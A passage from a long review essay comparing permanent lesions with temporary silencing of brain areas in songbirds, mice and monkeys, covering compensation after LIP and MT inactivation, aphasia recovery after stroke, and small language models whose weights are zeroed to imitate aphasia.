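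Guo and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that trained and hungry mice reached and grabbed normally as soon as the silencing ended, even with no pellet and no signal to start. They take this as evidence that cortical activity is enough to trigger the skill. Ending the silencing can therefore change behaviour, so the moments just after it are a poor baseline for normal performance.

### Songbirds that lose Nif

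Otchy and colleagues explained why silencing and destroying the same brain area give different results in zebra finches. A male zebra finch learns one song when young and repeats it almost unchanged for life. HVC, a brain area central to producing the song, receives input from a smaller area called Nif. Destroying HVC ruins the song. Birds that have lost Nif can still sing, but briefly silencing Nif badly disrupts the song.

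According to Bell and Bultitude's summary, Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif while recording from neurons in HVC. The song broke down much as it does when HVC itself is destroyed, and activity in HVC became abnormal. They then destroyed Nif in a similar experiment and kept recording. Just after the lesion, the song and HVC activity were disturbed in the same way as during silencing. Over the next one to two days, the song recovered and HVC activity returned to its pre-lesion state.

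Silencing and destroying Nif therefore have the same effect on the first day. Their effects seemed to differ because researchers test silenced birds within minutes or hours, but often test lesioned birds only after they have recovered from surgery.

A young finch needs weeks to learn its song, so the one or two days that recovery took seem too short for another area to have learned it from scratch. The song was probably stored outside Nif all along, and HVC needed some time to work properly without Nif's input. Otchy and colleagues describe the recovery as consistent with homeostatic regulation in HVC. This is close to von Monakow's account, except that the distant area readjusts itself instead of recovering passively. Song and HVC activity recovered together, but that doesn't prove that one recovery caused the other.

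A later experiment shows that song can return even if HVC does not go back to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers used a virus to put a nerve toxin into HVC's inhibitory neurons, which silenced them permanently. The song deteriorated quickly and recovered over several weeks, according to a reviewer of *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, an account of the same work. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that HVC neurons still fired less on average than in untreated birds 70 days after the injection, though this comparison included only four treated birds and three untreated ones. The damage also differed, since the toxin changed HVC itself, whereas the Nif lesion only removed an input. Still, the result makes it harder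 to assume that song returned after the loss of Nif simply because HVC's average activity recovered.

Brief silencing also has side effects in animals other than songbirds. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that premotor neurons, which help prepare movements, changed their firing on both sides of the brain within half an hour of a muscimol injection into the left motor cortex. Some stopped firing during movements, and others that had been nearly silent began to fire in large bursts. *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing a spot in the upper layers of the visual cortex in monkeys suppressed some neighbouring neurons and made others respond more. Von Monakow described a loss of function, but a distant area can also become too active, which may disturb behaviour just as much.

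### Two ways to read a recovery

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that came out of the songbird work. An area is instructive for a behaviour if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour uses. It is permissive if it only supplies a steady background input that keeps another area working. Nif appears to be permissive for song. In such cases, the deficit during brief silencing makes the area look more important than it is, and the recovery after its destruction is better evidence of its role.

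Losing an instructive area can also cause a sudden deficit followed by recovery, if another part of the brain takes over its work. In that case, the early deficit reflects the area's normal role, and the late test is misleading. Slonina and colleagues therefore object to treating recovery from a permanent lesion as a sign that the area was permissive, as some researchers do. They argue that brains and behaviour are flexible enough for other circuits to replace an instructive one. The animal may also recover from the operation itself, relearn the task, or solve it by attending to different cues. An experimenter who measures only how often the animal answers correctly can't distinguish between these explanations.

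How fast an animal recovers, and what the recovery depends on, can give some indication of whether it recovered through homeostatic changes or by learning to do the task in another way. Mice use the barrel cortex to process touch from their whiskers. According to Quintana and colleagues, briefly silencing it impaired mice on a whisker task, but after it was destroyed they recovered completely in about two days, as fast as the finches. The mice's recovery depended on experience, which suggests that they were learning another way to do the task. However, homeostatic changes may also depend on what an animal does, and Quintana and colleagues leave both explanations open.

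In the auditory cortex, timing alone can't explain the disagreement. Mice that had learned to tell pure tones apart recovered within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but they did not recover when researchers silenced it with light for just as long. Quintana and colleagues say that destroying tissue may trigger compensation that silencing does not. Another possibility follows from Slonina and colleagues' point about incomplete silencing. A silenced area usually keeps some activity, and the areas that receive it may keep responding as if it still carried information about the sound. A lesion removes that misleading signal. Li and Janson's spoofing is a similar problem in language models, in which the value that replaces a component's output misleads later layers.

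Results for the auditory cortex as a whole show that silencing and destroying an area do not always conflict. Slonina and colleagues compared the severity of the deficits across many experiments:

| Animals and task | After destruction | During temporary silencing |
|---|---|---|
| Rodents, detecting a sound | None | Mild to severe |
| Rodents, telling frequencies apart | None to mild | Mild to severe |
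| Carnivores, finding where a sound comes from | Severe | Severe |

The rows come from different studies with different methods, so they are only a rough guide. In rodents, the larger deficits during silencing than after lesions could mean that the auditory cortex is permissive for simple tasks, or that other circuits replace it easily. In carnivores, both silencing and lesions severely impair the ability to locate a sound, which is hard to explain as a passing disturbance.

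A lasting deficit can also exaggerate an area's role, because neurons elsewhere that sent their output to the destroyed area may die. Quintana and colleagues studied seven mice that had lost the primary visual cortex. The mice recovered much but not all of their ability to detect faint patterns, and the part of the thalamus that sends input to this cortex had lost many of its neurons. The remaining deficit could come from the missing cortex or from the damage to the thalamus. Waiting for the brain to stabilize therefore removes a lesion's temporary side effects but not its permanent ones.

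To test whether another brain area has taken over a lost function, researchers can let the animal recover and then damage the suspected substitute. Lopes and colleagues describe two early attempts in monkeys. Charles Sherrington and his collaborators removed the entire arm area of the motor cortex. After a period of weakness, the monkeys could climb and peel bananas again. The researchers then removed the neighbouring cortex and the motor cortex of the other hemisphere, but the recovered arm got no worse, so they could not tell where the recovery had come from.

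Paul Glees and Jonathan Cole later removed smaller patches that controlled only the thumb, the index finger or the arm. Their monkeys recovered too, apart from some weakness in fine finger movements. Stimulating the cortex next to the lesion moved the affected fingers, and removing that cortex brought the weakness back. This suggests that the neighbouring cortex had taken over. To confirm this, one would also have to remove the same neighbouring cortex in a monkey without the first lesion, because that alone might weaken the fingers. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Sherrington's, because his larger lesion probably left too little of the arm area's connection to the spinal cord for neighbouring cortex to use.

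### The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus

The eye-movement system is the clearest case of recovery hiding a damaged area's normal function. Monkeys recover their saccades after losing either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but not after losing both. Each structure has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, so one might conclude from the lesions alone that they are independent routes and either is enough to produce saccades.

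If so, silencing the colliculus should not stop the frontal eye field from triggering saccades. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment that tested this by injecting the anaesthetic lidocaine into the colliculus and stimulating the frontal eye field with a weak current. In about half of the cases no saccade followed, and in the rest, where the eyes landed varied abnormally. Bell and Bultitude conclude that the frontal eye field can make up for the loss of the colliculus only after a delay, during which the system reorganises. However, lidocaine also blocks nerve fibres that pass through the injected tissue, so it may have interrupted some of the frontal eye field's own connections. Saccades triggered by a current are also not the same as those the monkey makes by choice.

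Studies that temporarily silenced the frontal eye field gave results that do not fully match those for the colliculus. Muscimol injected there makes a monkey's saccades miss their targets. In humans, researchers have used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces currents in the cortex below. Patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field are worse than healthy people at holding back unwanted eye movements, but magnetic stimulation of the same area had the opposite effect, making healthy people better at it. Compensation may not explain this difference, because magnetic stimulation can excite tissue as well as suppress it, and damage from strokes and injuries is rarely confined to a single area.

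The lasting deficit after the loss of both structures shows that a recovered monkey relies on whichever one it still has. It doesn't show what changed during the recovery. The surviving structure may have learned to produce saccades that the other used to produce. Or it may have sent the same signals as before, and the brainstem, having lost half of its input, needed time to become sensitive enough to respond to them. The second possibility would be diaschisis in the brainstem, followed by a homeostatic recovery like the one in HVC. The two ways of reading a recovery would then both be partly right, because the lost structure did contribute to saccades, but the early deficit made that contribution look larger than it was. Recordings from the surviving structure and the brainstem, before the loss and throughout the recovery, could distinguish these possibilities.

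## Monkeys and mice that compensate for a brain area while it is silenced

A zebra finch that has lost Nif needs a day or two to sing normally again. Some animals compensate much faster, while the experimenter is still silencing a brain area, so a test that averages over a whole session can miss the deficit. This possibility is central to a dispute about the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in the monkey's parietal cortex.

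### Silencing LIP without affecting decisions

Researchers often study decisions by showing a monkey a patch of noisy motion. The monkey judges whether the motion is mostly left or right and answers with a saccade to one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion, and neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) respond to a target in a particular part of the visual field. While the monkey watches, the firing of LIP neurons ramps up or down at a rate that depends on the strength of the motion. Neurons that add up evidence for a choice should behave like this, so an influential model holds that LIP either adds up the evidence or reflects the result.

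Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from areas MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced these areas with muscimol. They measured how closely a neuron's activity followed the monkey's decision using choice probability, which is the probability that the neuron fires more on a random trial with one choice than on a random trial with the other, given the same stimulus. A value of 0.5 means that firing and choice are unrelated. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

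The knockouts gave the opposite ranking. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% over six sessions, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions. The reduction from silencing LIP was not statistically significant, and the monkeys did not become biased towards either target. Electrodes next to the injection confirmed that the drug had silenced the neurons.

The same injections did affect a task in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP about 9% less often. Each hemisphere deals mainly with the opposite side of space, so this is the side that a loss of LIP should affect. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen, 2018) reports a larger bias, with a reduction of 23 to 36%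 for saccades and 11 to 12% for reaches. Saccades to a single target remained normal.

Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear to be critical for the decision and may be feedback from elsewhere. They also checked whether the monkeys were compensating for the loss of LIP. Performance after LIP injections showed no trend within sessions, and any trend across sessions also appeared after control injections. In 13 sessions they tested the monkeys during the drug infusion and found no temporary deficit. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less, and again found no clear effect. They acknowledged that areas working in parallel might still make LIP unnecessary for these tasks.

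### A bias that fades while LIP stays silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that LIP's role had gone undetected because some neurons were unaffected by the silencing. They first mapped the LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look, and found them across 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back and 3 to 7 millimetres from top to bottom. They then silenced an area of cortex in one hemisphere about 1.5 times as large as Katz and colleagues had, and tracked each monkey's choices throughout every session.

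Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. The other two saw two targets appear on opposite sides, up to 240 milliseconds apart, and after a delay had to look where the first one had been. The researchers silenced LIP with muscimol in three monkeys and chemogenetically, with the drug clozapine, in the fourth.

In the first 100 trials after the inactivation, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. In sessions with a clear bias, they chose that target correctly about 60% of the time at first, compared with 80 to 100% for the other target. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by trial 500.

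| Monkey | Task | Method | Within a session | From session to session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direction of motion | Muscimol | Bias faded | Bias weakened |
| 2 | Direction of motion | Muscimol | Bias faded (borderline, p = 0.06) | Bias weakened |
| 3 | Order of targets | Muscimol | Bias faded | Bias weakened |
| 4 | Order of targets | Chemogenetics | Bias faded | No change detected |

In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next, even though they rested for at least three days between sessions. The fourth monkey's bias depended strongly on the dose of clozapine, so random variation in the dose between sessions could have masked a similar change. Mice can also compensate across days. When experimenters used light to suppress part of the secondary motor cortex on one side, the mice had severe trouble moving their eyes to the opposite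 side on the first day, but on later days the same suppression no longer prevented the movement.

Jeurissen and colleagues checked whether the monkeys had recovered because the drug wore off. They left an electrode in LIP while the monkeys worked, and the neurons stayed silent for the whole session. The drug also silenced them in the later sessions, when the bias was weaker. At the end of a session, the researchers offered two of the monkeys equal pieces of fruit on the left and right. Both strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, a sign of neglect, the tendency to overlook one side of space. So silencing LIP still affected behaviour, although the monkeys had largely stopped showing the bias in the decision task. Their saccades were also normal in speed, timing and accuracy, so it is unlikely that difficulty moving the eyes caused the bias or that a recovery of eye movements made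 it fade.

The analysis of fading within sessions included only sessions with a significant bias in the first 100 trials. This selection exaggerates the initial bias, because some sessions qualify partly by chance. But it would produce a sudden drop after trial 100, not a gradual decline over several hundred trials. The decline across sessions is less certain in monkey 1. It received 45 microlitres of muscimol in its first session and usually 20 in later ones, so part of its recovery may reflect the smaller dose.

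### Why the two LIP experiments disagree

Jeurissen and colleagues think that Katz and colleagues silenced only a fraction of the relevant neurons, and that neurons at the edge of the silenced tissue compensated quickly. This fits one of Jeurissen and colleagues' own sessions, in which they injected monkey 1 with only 8 microlitres and its behaviour did not change. Katz and colleagues injected 7.4 microlitres on average, at a similar concentration. But this was monkey 1's fourth session, and its bias had already been shrinking, so the small dose may not be the reason.

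In some sessions, Katz and colleagues tested their monkeys during the infusion, and these results are harder to explain. If compensation takes a few hundred trials, a temporary bias should have appeared, but none did. Perhaps the infusion, which took 15 to 30 minutes, silenced the tissue slowly enough for compensation to keep pace. Neither group tested this explanation, though von Monakow had noted something similar in patients whose lesions grew slowly.

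Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that Katz and colleagues' display was too easy to see. A monkey that can judge the motion at a glance does not need to add up evidence, and LIP might then contribute little. The display showed seven pulses of motion in a row, and silencing MT reduced the influence of each pulse on the monkeys' judgments by roughly the same amount. This suggests that the monkeys used motion from the whole display, but it does not prove that they added it up, since a monkey that relied on a different single pulse in each trial would produce the same average. Katz and colleagues also saw no effect of silencing LIP with traditional moving dots, but they tried this only twice.

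How the brain compensates is also unknown. Jeurissen and colleagues could not tell whether the compensation came from parts of LIP that the drug missed, from LIP in the other hemisphere, or from frontal areas whose neurons respond similarly. They suggest that downstream areas may detect that their usual source is compromised and switch to another, but they did not test how this would happen.

The monkeys may also have learned to correct their answers without any other area taking over LIP's function. In the decision tasks, a biased monkey makes errors and loses juice, so it has a reason to choose the affected side more often. LIP inactivation still produced a bias in the fruit test and in free choices between equally rewarded targets, where no answer was wrong. Learning from errors would explain why the monkeys recovered in the decision tasks but not in these two. Testing them in a decision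 task without feedback on their answers would help to separate the two explanations.

### Compensation within a single trial

A similar recovery occurs in MT, where lost rewards cannot easily explain it. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used a laser to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that prefer the same direction of motion. The light was effective for at most half a millimetre and came on in a random half of the trials. The two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and on some trials they could take a small guaranteed reward instead of answering, a choice that shows how confident they were.

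Suppressing a cluster made the monkeys choose its preferred direction slightly less often. The researchers measured this bias as the extra motion needed to cancel it, in percentage points of dots moving together. In sessions long enough to compare early and late trials, the bias was 3.5 points in the first 500 trials and 0.7 points afterwards, and the later figure is not reliably different from zero. Over the same period, the suppression grew on average from 28% of the neurons' activity to 40%. The monkeys also earned about 4% more reward on laser trials than on other trials, so they had no losses from which to learn a correction.

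The bias was also larger on short trials. The motion and the laser stayed on together for a random time between 95 and 925 milliseconds, and the bias was 4.7 points on trials shorter than about 350 milliseconds and 0.6 points on longer ones. If the suppression had removed the same amount of evidence at every moment, the same extra motion would have cancelled the bias on short and long trials, because the lost evidence and the evidence from the dots would both have grown with time.

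The laser suppressed early activity equally on short and long trials, and the monkeys could not yet have known how long a trial would last. They are therefore unlikely to have based their answers on different parts of the motion in short and long trials. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that, within a few tenths of a second, downstream areas give less weight to the abnormal signal and draw more on other sources, such as the rest of MT or other visual areas. After several hundred trials, the downstream areas may do this from the start of each trial, which would explain why the bias disappears even on short ones. The researchers compare this to diaschisis and call their account speculative.

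The evidence for compensation within a trial is weaker than the large difference suggests. Most single sessions showed no reliable effect on behaviour, so the researchers pooled the sessions and kept only trials in which activity dropped by more than 25%, a cutoff they call arbitrary. The difference between short and long trials was clear for confidence (p = 0.002) but only marginal for choices (p = 0.04).

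The muscimol experiment shows that monkeys can't always compensate for a loss in MT. Katz and colleagues' monkeys watched each motion display for 1,050 milliseconds, long enough for the fast compensation, but their deficit was large and lasted through the session. The results probably differed because of how much of MT was left. Fetsch and colleagues suppressed a small cluster of neurons and left many others that responded to the same patch of dots, while the muscimol silenced most or all of the neurons for the part of the visual field where the dots appeared. When Katz and colleagues moved the display to another part, the monkeys performed normally again.

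The brain may also compensate more easily for missing activity than for added activity. In an earlier experiment with one of the same monkeys, electrical stimulation of MT and a neighbouring area biased choices without fading over the session. Fetsch and colleagues could not tell whether the bias persisted because stimulation adds activity or because it uses electricity instead of light.

### One hemisphere restores the other

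The monkey experiments do not show what compensates for the silenced area. A mouse experiment comes much closer, because the researchers could also silence the suspected source of the compensation and cut its connection to the silenced area.

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied neurons that maintain a plan for a movement. A mouse learns which way to move, then has to wait for a signal before moving. During this delay, neurons in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres fire in a pattern that depends on the planned direction. This activity affects the movement. In an earlier version of the task, in which mice licked to the left or right, silencing the area on one side for the whole delay made the mice lick more towards that side.

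Briefly silencing one hemisphere had little effect, as long as the silencing ended before the mouse had to move. Janelia/HHMI's *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes how the neurons started firing again once the laser was off and soon reached the level they would have had without the interruption. The mice then moved in the right direction. This recovery was puzzling because existing models of such circuits predicted that the activity would continue from where it had stopped and stay behind for the rest of the delay.

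The simplest explanation was that the silenced neurons copy the plan from somewhere else, most obviously the other hemisphere. In one of two tests of this idea, the researchers silenced both hemispheres at once. The activity that distinguishes one plan from the other did not return, and the mice performed poorly. If a third area had held the plan on its own and supplied it to both sides, it should have restored that activity. The result doesn't rule out every other area, because an area that depends on the premotor cortex would have lost the plan too.

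The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. Each hemisphere could still hold a plan by itself. But when they silenced one hemisphere in these mice, it no longer recovered, although the other was undisturbed. The recovery therefore depends on information from the other hemisphere.

Li and colleagues call this modular redundancy: the brain has two modules that can each do the job, and the connection between them lets an undisturbed module correct a disturbed one. When the researchers added a second, connected module to existing models, the models recovered as the mice had. As with self-repair in a language model, knocking out only one part leads to a large underestimate of what the two parts do together.

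The silenced area was working again by the time the mice moved, whereas the monkeys had to manage without LIP. The mouse experiment therefore explains how a plan can survive an interruption, but it doesn't show that the other hemisphere could take over for a whole session. Not all mice have this arrangement. In *Modularity and Robustness of Frontal Cortical Networks*, Li discusses later recordings from both hemispheres at once. In some mice, each hemisphere kept its information about the choice while the other was disturbed, and the robustness depended on this independence. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025), who followed the same premotor neurons while mice learned, say it is still unclear how the arrangement develops.

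Areas within one hemisphere can also cover for each other. In *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, researchers silenced two areas that control a mouse's forelimb, separately and together. Silencing either area during a delay did not impair the mice's ability to tell stimuli apart. When the mice had to answer, silencing both areas, even at lower laser power, impaired performance more than silencing one. The researchers could not tell whether the two areas are redundant or whether other areas compensated when only one was silenced.

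### More activity in connected areas

If other areas compensate for LIP, they might become more active while it is silenced. Melanie Wilke, Igor Kagan and Richard Andersen looked for this increase in *Functional imaging reveals rapid reorganization of cortical activity after parietal inactivation in monkeys* (2012) by scanning monkeys that chose between two remembered targets while LIP was silenced in one hemisphere. The monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often, but when they did choose it, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active than in control sessions. Katz and colleagues cite this study as an exception to the general lack of evidence for compensation within a session.

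These areas may have helped the monkey choose the affected side, but the scans alone cannot establish that, because they measure neuronal activity only indirectly. Klink, Aubry and colleagues (2021) warn in *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* that an intervention can also affect blood vessels, and that scans can hardly distinguish this from a change in the neurons.

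Even a real increase in firing need not be compensation. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus while recording from LIP. LIP neurons reached a higher firing rate just before the monkey decided, on average 26.4 instead of 20.6. The researchers concluded that the colliculus normally helps to end a decision once LIP activity is high enough. With the colliculus silenced, the decision took longer and LIP activity kept building up.

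Knocking out a second area is more informative about compensation than observing an increase in its activity. Klink and colleagues describe two monkeys that lost part of the prefrontal cortex in the left hemisphere. The coupling between frontal areas fell but was close to normal again eight weeks later. After the monkeys also lost the matching part on the right, the coupling stayed disrupted. The mice showed a similar pattern, but over seconds instead of weeks. The intact right side may have supported the first recovery, although the larger total loss could also explain why the coupling did not recover the second time.

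### When a null result counts against a causal role

Jeurissen and colleagues point out that a null result does not rule out a causal role. Katz and colleagues found that monkeys can make these decisions with much of LIP silenced in one hemisphere, but LIP may still contribute to the decision when it is working.

A null result would be stronger evidence if recordings showed that the drug had reached nearly all the relevant neurons, and if the animal showed no deficit in the first trials of its first session, before it had any chance to learn. Other areas would have even less opportunity to adjust if LIP were silenced on a small, random share of trials and the motion were too brief for the fast compensation seen in MT.

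Silencing LIP together with its likely substitutes would give the most direct evidence. An experimenter could silence the frontal eye field, measure the deficit, and then silence LIP too to see whether the deficit grows. The same test could be done with LIP silenced in both hemispheres. If silencing LIP still made no difference, it would be much harder to argue that these substitutes had been hiding its role. A larger deficit would show that the animal depends on LIP when the other areas are silent, but not how much LIP contributes when they are all working.

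## Recovery of language after stroke, and language models damaged to imitate aphasia

A monkey can compensate for a silenced brain area within a few hundred trials, but people who lose language after a stroke recover over weeks, months or years. Researchers still disagree about which parts of the brain make recovery possible. They cannot choose where a stroke occurs or repeat it, so several groups have started to damage language models instead and compare the models' errors with those of patients.

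### How much language returns

Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often a stroke in the left hemisphere. It can affect speaking, understanding speech, reading or writing. According to *Exploring Language Recovery Pattern in Persons with Aphasia*, about a third of stroke survivors have it, and even those who get no speech therapy tend to improve somewhat.

Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery from aphasia in the first year after stroke*, tested 334 people within five days of a left-hemisphere stroke and found aphasia in 218 of them. They tried to test these patients again after one month, three months and a year. Most recovered well, including most of those with large frontal lesions that extended into neighbouring lobes. Moderate or severe aphasia was common after a year only in patients with extensive damage to the temporal and parietal lobes, or throughout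 the area that the middle cerebral artery supplies. Some abilities returned faster than others, and Wilson and colleagues suggested that this was because the brain represents some abilities more redundantly.

Many patients never recover fully. *Improving Production of Treated and Untreated Verbs in Aphasia* cites a study in which aphasia cleared up within days in 38% of patients, but 43% still had it 18 months after the stroke.

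The share who recover also depends on the test's threshold for aphasia. *Grey and white matter atrophy 1 year after stroke aphasia* used the Token Test, in which patients follow spoken instructions about coloured shapes. Between three months and a year after the stroke, patients with aphasia gained a median of only one point, with individual changes from −9 to +7, but 12 of 24 no longer met the threshold for aphasia. As a group they still did worse than other stroke patients. Someone just below the threshold at three months could cross it by chance, so the 12 patients did not necessarily all regain normal language.

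### Which tissue does the work

Part of the early recovery may be diaschisis wearing off, as intact areas connected to the lesion start working normally again. The other explanations differ over which tissue supports the recovered language. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes three, including the perilesional hypothesis, that language recovers in the tissue around the lesion, and the laterality-shift hypothesis, that it moves to the matching areas of the right hemisphere.

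Under the disinhibition hypothesis, the right hemisphere does become more active, but this does not help much. The left hemisphere normally inhibits the right through the fibres that connect them, so a lesion on the left lets the right become more active. That activity may even slow recovery by inhibiting the surviving language areas on the left. The backup heads in GPT-2 small also become active when other heads stop inhibiting them, but their activity supports the correct answer.

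Stefaniak, Halai and Lambon Ralph (2020) group the possible mechanisms differently, under two principles explained in *A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020). The first is degeneracy, meaning that structurally different networks can support the same ability. After a stroke, the brain could use a previously quiet pathway or regions that do not normally handle language. The second is variable neurodisplacement, named after car engines that shut off some cylinders when they don't need full power. Neural activity uses energy, so the brain may run parts of the language network at a low level during easy tasks and increase their activity during hard ones. For someone with aphasia, an ordinary sentence may be hard enough to need this spare capacity.

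If spare capacity explains the extra activity in patients, healthy people should show it too when the task is hard for them. More activity in patients than in healthy people doing the same task is therefore weak evidence that the brain has reorganised. The comparison would be fairer if researchers made the task equally difficult for both groups.

The mechanism of recovery probably also depends on the lesion. According to *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, a partly damaged system can relearn, but when the damage is severe, recovery depends on whether another system can produce the same result. For example, people can read aloud by recognising whole words or by working out the sounds from the spelling. A reader who loses the first method can still use the second for regularly spelled words.

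### Evidence for and against a move to the right hemisphere

Saur and colleagues (2006), in *Dynamics of language reorganization after stroke*, scanned 14 patients three times, on average about 2, 12 and 321 days after the stroke, while they did a speech comprehension task. At the first scan, the surviving language areas on the left hardly responded. By the second, activity had risen on both sides, with its peak in the right hemisphere's counterpart of Broca's area, a frontal area involved in speech. The patients whose activity had risen most in that area and in the supplementary motor area had improved the most. By the third scan, the peak had moved back to the left and the patients' language had improved further.

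The weak early response looks like diaschisis, and the later rise on the right could be takeover, disinhibition or spare capacity. The link with improvement counts against the idea that activity on the right hinders recovery. But the improvement may have caused the activity, because patients may show more activity when they understand more of what they hear. The return to the left suggests that any help from the right was mostly temporary, at least on average in this small group.

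Later studies that followed groups of patients have contradicted each other. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood* finds contrasting results for activity and connectivity, and argues that averaging over people whose strokes differ in size and location makes this inevitable. A patient with a small lesion may be able to use the tissue around it, but a large lesion may leave little of it. *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes a similar proposed hierarchy, in which patients recover best if the normal pattern of activity returns in the dominant hemisphere, usually the left. This is less likely after a large lesion.

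Averaging over different abilities may be just as misleading. *The multidimensional nature of aphasia recovery post-stroke* identified three dimensions in patients' language: fluency, speech sounds, and semantics combined with executive function. Different kinds of improvement were associated with changes in different brain regions, so the right hemisphere might help with one ability but not another.

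Studies of nerve tracts seem to link recovery from aphasia to the left hemisphere, but mainly because researchers looked there. *Diffusion Tensor Tractography Studies on Recovery Mechanisms of Aphasia in Stroke Patients* reviewed 12 studies. Eight attributed recovery to tracts in the dominant hemisphere, two to fibres between the hemispheres, and two to tracts in the other hemisphere. Ten of the 12 examined the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle that connects frontal and temporal language areas, and eight of those ten focused on the dominant side.

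The right arcuate fasciculus can change as well. *Diffusion Tensor Imaging Studies on Arcuate Fasciculus in Stroke Patients* describes six people with long-standing Broca's aphasia, in which speech is slow and effortful. After 75 to 80 sessions of a therapy based on intonation, scans showed more fibres and a larger volume in the right arcuate fasciculus. The therapy may have changed the tract without that change improving their speech. Another patient recovered very well over two years of treatment, even though a stroke had completely damaged his left arcuate fasciculus. Recovery is therefore possible without the left tract, but his case doesn't show what replaced it.

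A more direct test would be to briefly silence the right hemisphere's language areas in recovered patients and compare the effect with that in healthy people, whose right hemisphere may also contribute to language.

### Whether the brain reorganises

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that intact brain areas do not take on new functions after an injury. They re-examine classic studies of amputation, blindness, deafness and stroke. When a monkey loses a finger, for instance, the part of the cortex that responded to it begins to respond to the neighbouring fingers, and researchers have usually concluded that this part had been reassigned to those fingers. But researchers map the cortex by assigning each spot to whichever finger drives it most strongly, which hides its weaker responses. If the spots already responded weakly to the neighbouring fingers, the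 map can change completely even though the neurons have only strengthened an existing response.

Makin and Krakauer accept that patients recover and that practice changes the brain. In their view, learning and homeostatic plasticity strengthen existing connections within limits set by the brain's structure, even in early childhood. For aphasia, this would mean that the right hemisphere can support language after a stroke only because it already had some capacity to do so.

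The disagreement is partly about what "reorganisation" means. Strictly, it means that an area with no relevant capacity learns to process language after a stroke, and there is little sign that this happens. The word can also cover a lasting change in how much each area contributes. A patient who has come to depend on the right hemisphere meets this broader definition, whatever that hemisphere could do before. The broader definition is the one that matters to a surgeon about to operate on the right side of that patient's brain.

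The claim is also hard to test, because whatever an area does after recovery, one can say that it had the capacity all along. To make the claim easier to test, researchers would need to measure the capacity before the injury, or estimate it by briefly silencing the left hemisphere in healthy people. Any ability that appeared at once would have existed already. An ability that appeared only after weeks of practice could more plausibly have been learned, although diaschisis could also have hidden it at first.

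### A two-hemisphere network that relearns

Chang and Lambon Ralph built a neural network that produces spoken words through two pathways, one for each hemisphere. They gave the left pathway more processing capacity but did not assign either pathway a particular part of the work. During training, the left pathway came to do more of the work, while the right still contributed. This matches brain activity in healthy speakers, which is stronger on the left but present on both sides.

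They then damaged the network and trained it further to imitate relearning after a stroke. Damage to the left pathway caused lasting problems, as in chronic aphasia, while damage to the right did much less harm. Further training restored part of the lost performance. The same network therefore reproduced normal lateralisation, the greater harm from left-sided strokes, and partial recovery.

Chang and Lambon Ralph built the difference in capacity into the network, so it can't show why the left hemisphere dominates in people, but it does show that such a difference is enough to produce all three patterns. The network also shows how Makin and Krakauer's view could apply to aphasia. The right pathway was already helping to produce words before the damage, so further training could improve its performance without giving it a new function. Unlike self-repair in a language model, such training changes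 the weights.

### Zeroing weights and scoring the symptoms

The language models in the following studies received no training after the damage. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, studied five small models of about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They damaged one weight matrix in one layer at a time, either one of four in the attention heads or one of three in the MLP, by setting 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its weights to zero. A partly damaged component still produces an output, so later layers may receive a distorted signal instead of none.

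The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for systems that only write. The prompts test connected writing, comprehension of words and sentences, and repetition. Roll and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, mark each of the 112,426 answers for 21 possible symptoms. Gemini marked 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech, in the same way. The texts came from people with one of five types of aphasia and from people without aphasia.

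Every symptom that they scored appeared in the models, but some were far more common in one group than in the other.

| Symptom | Texts from people | Answers from models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

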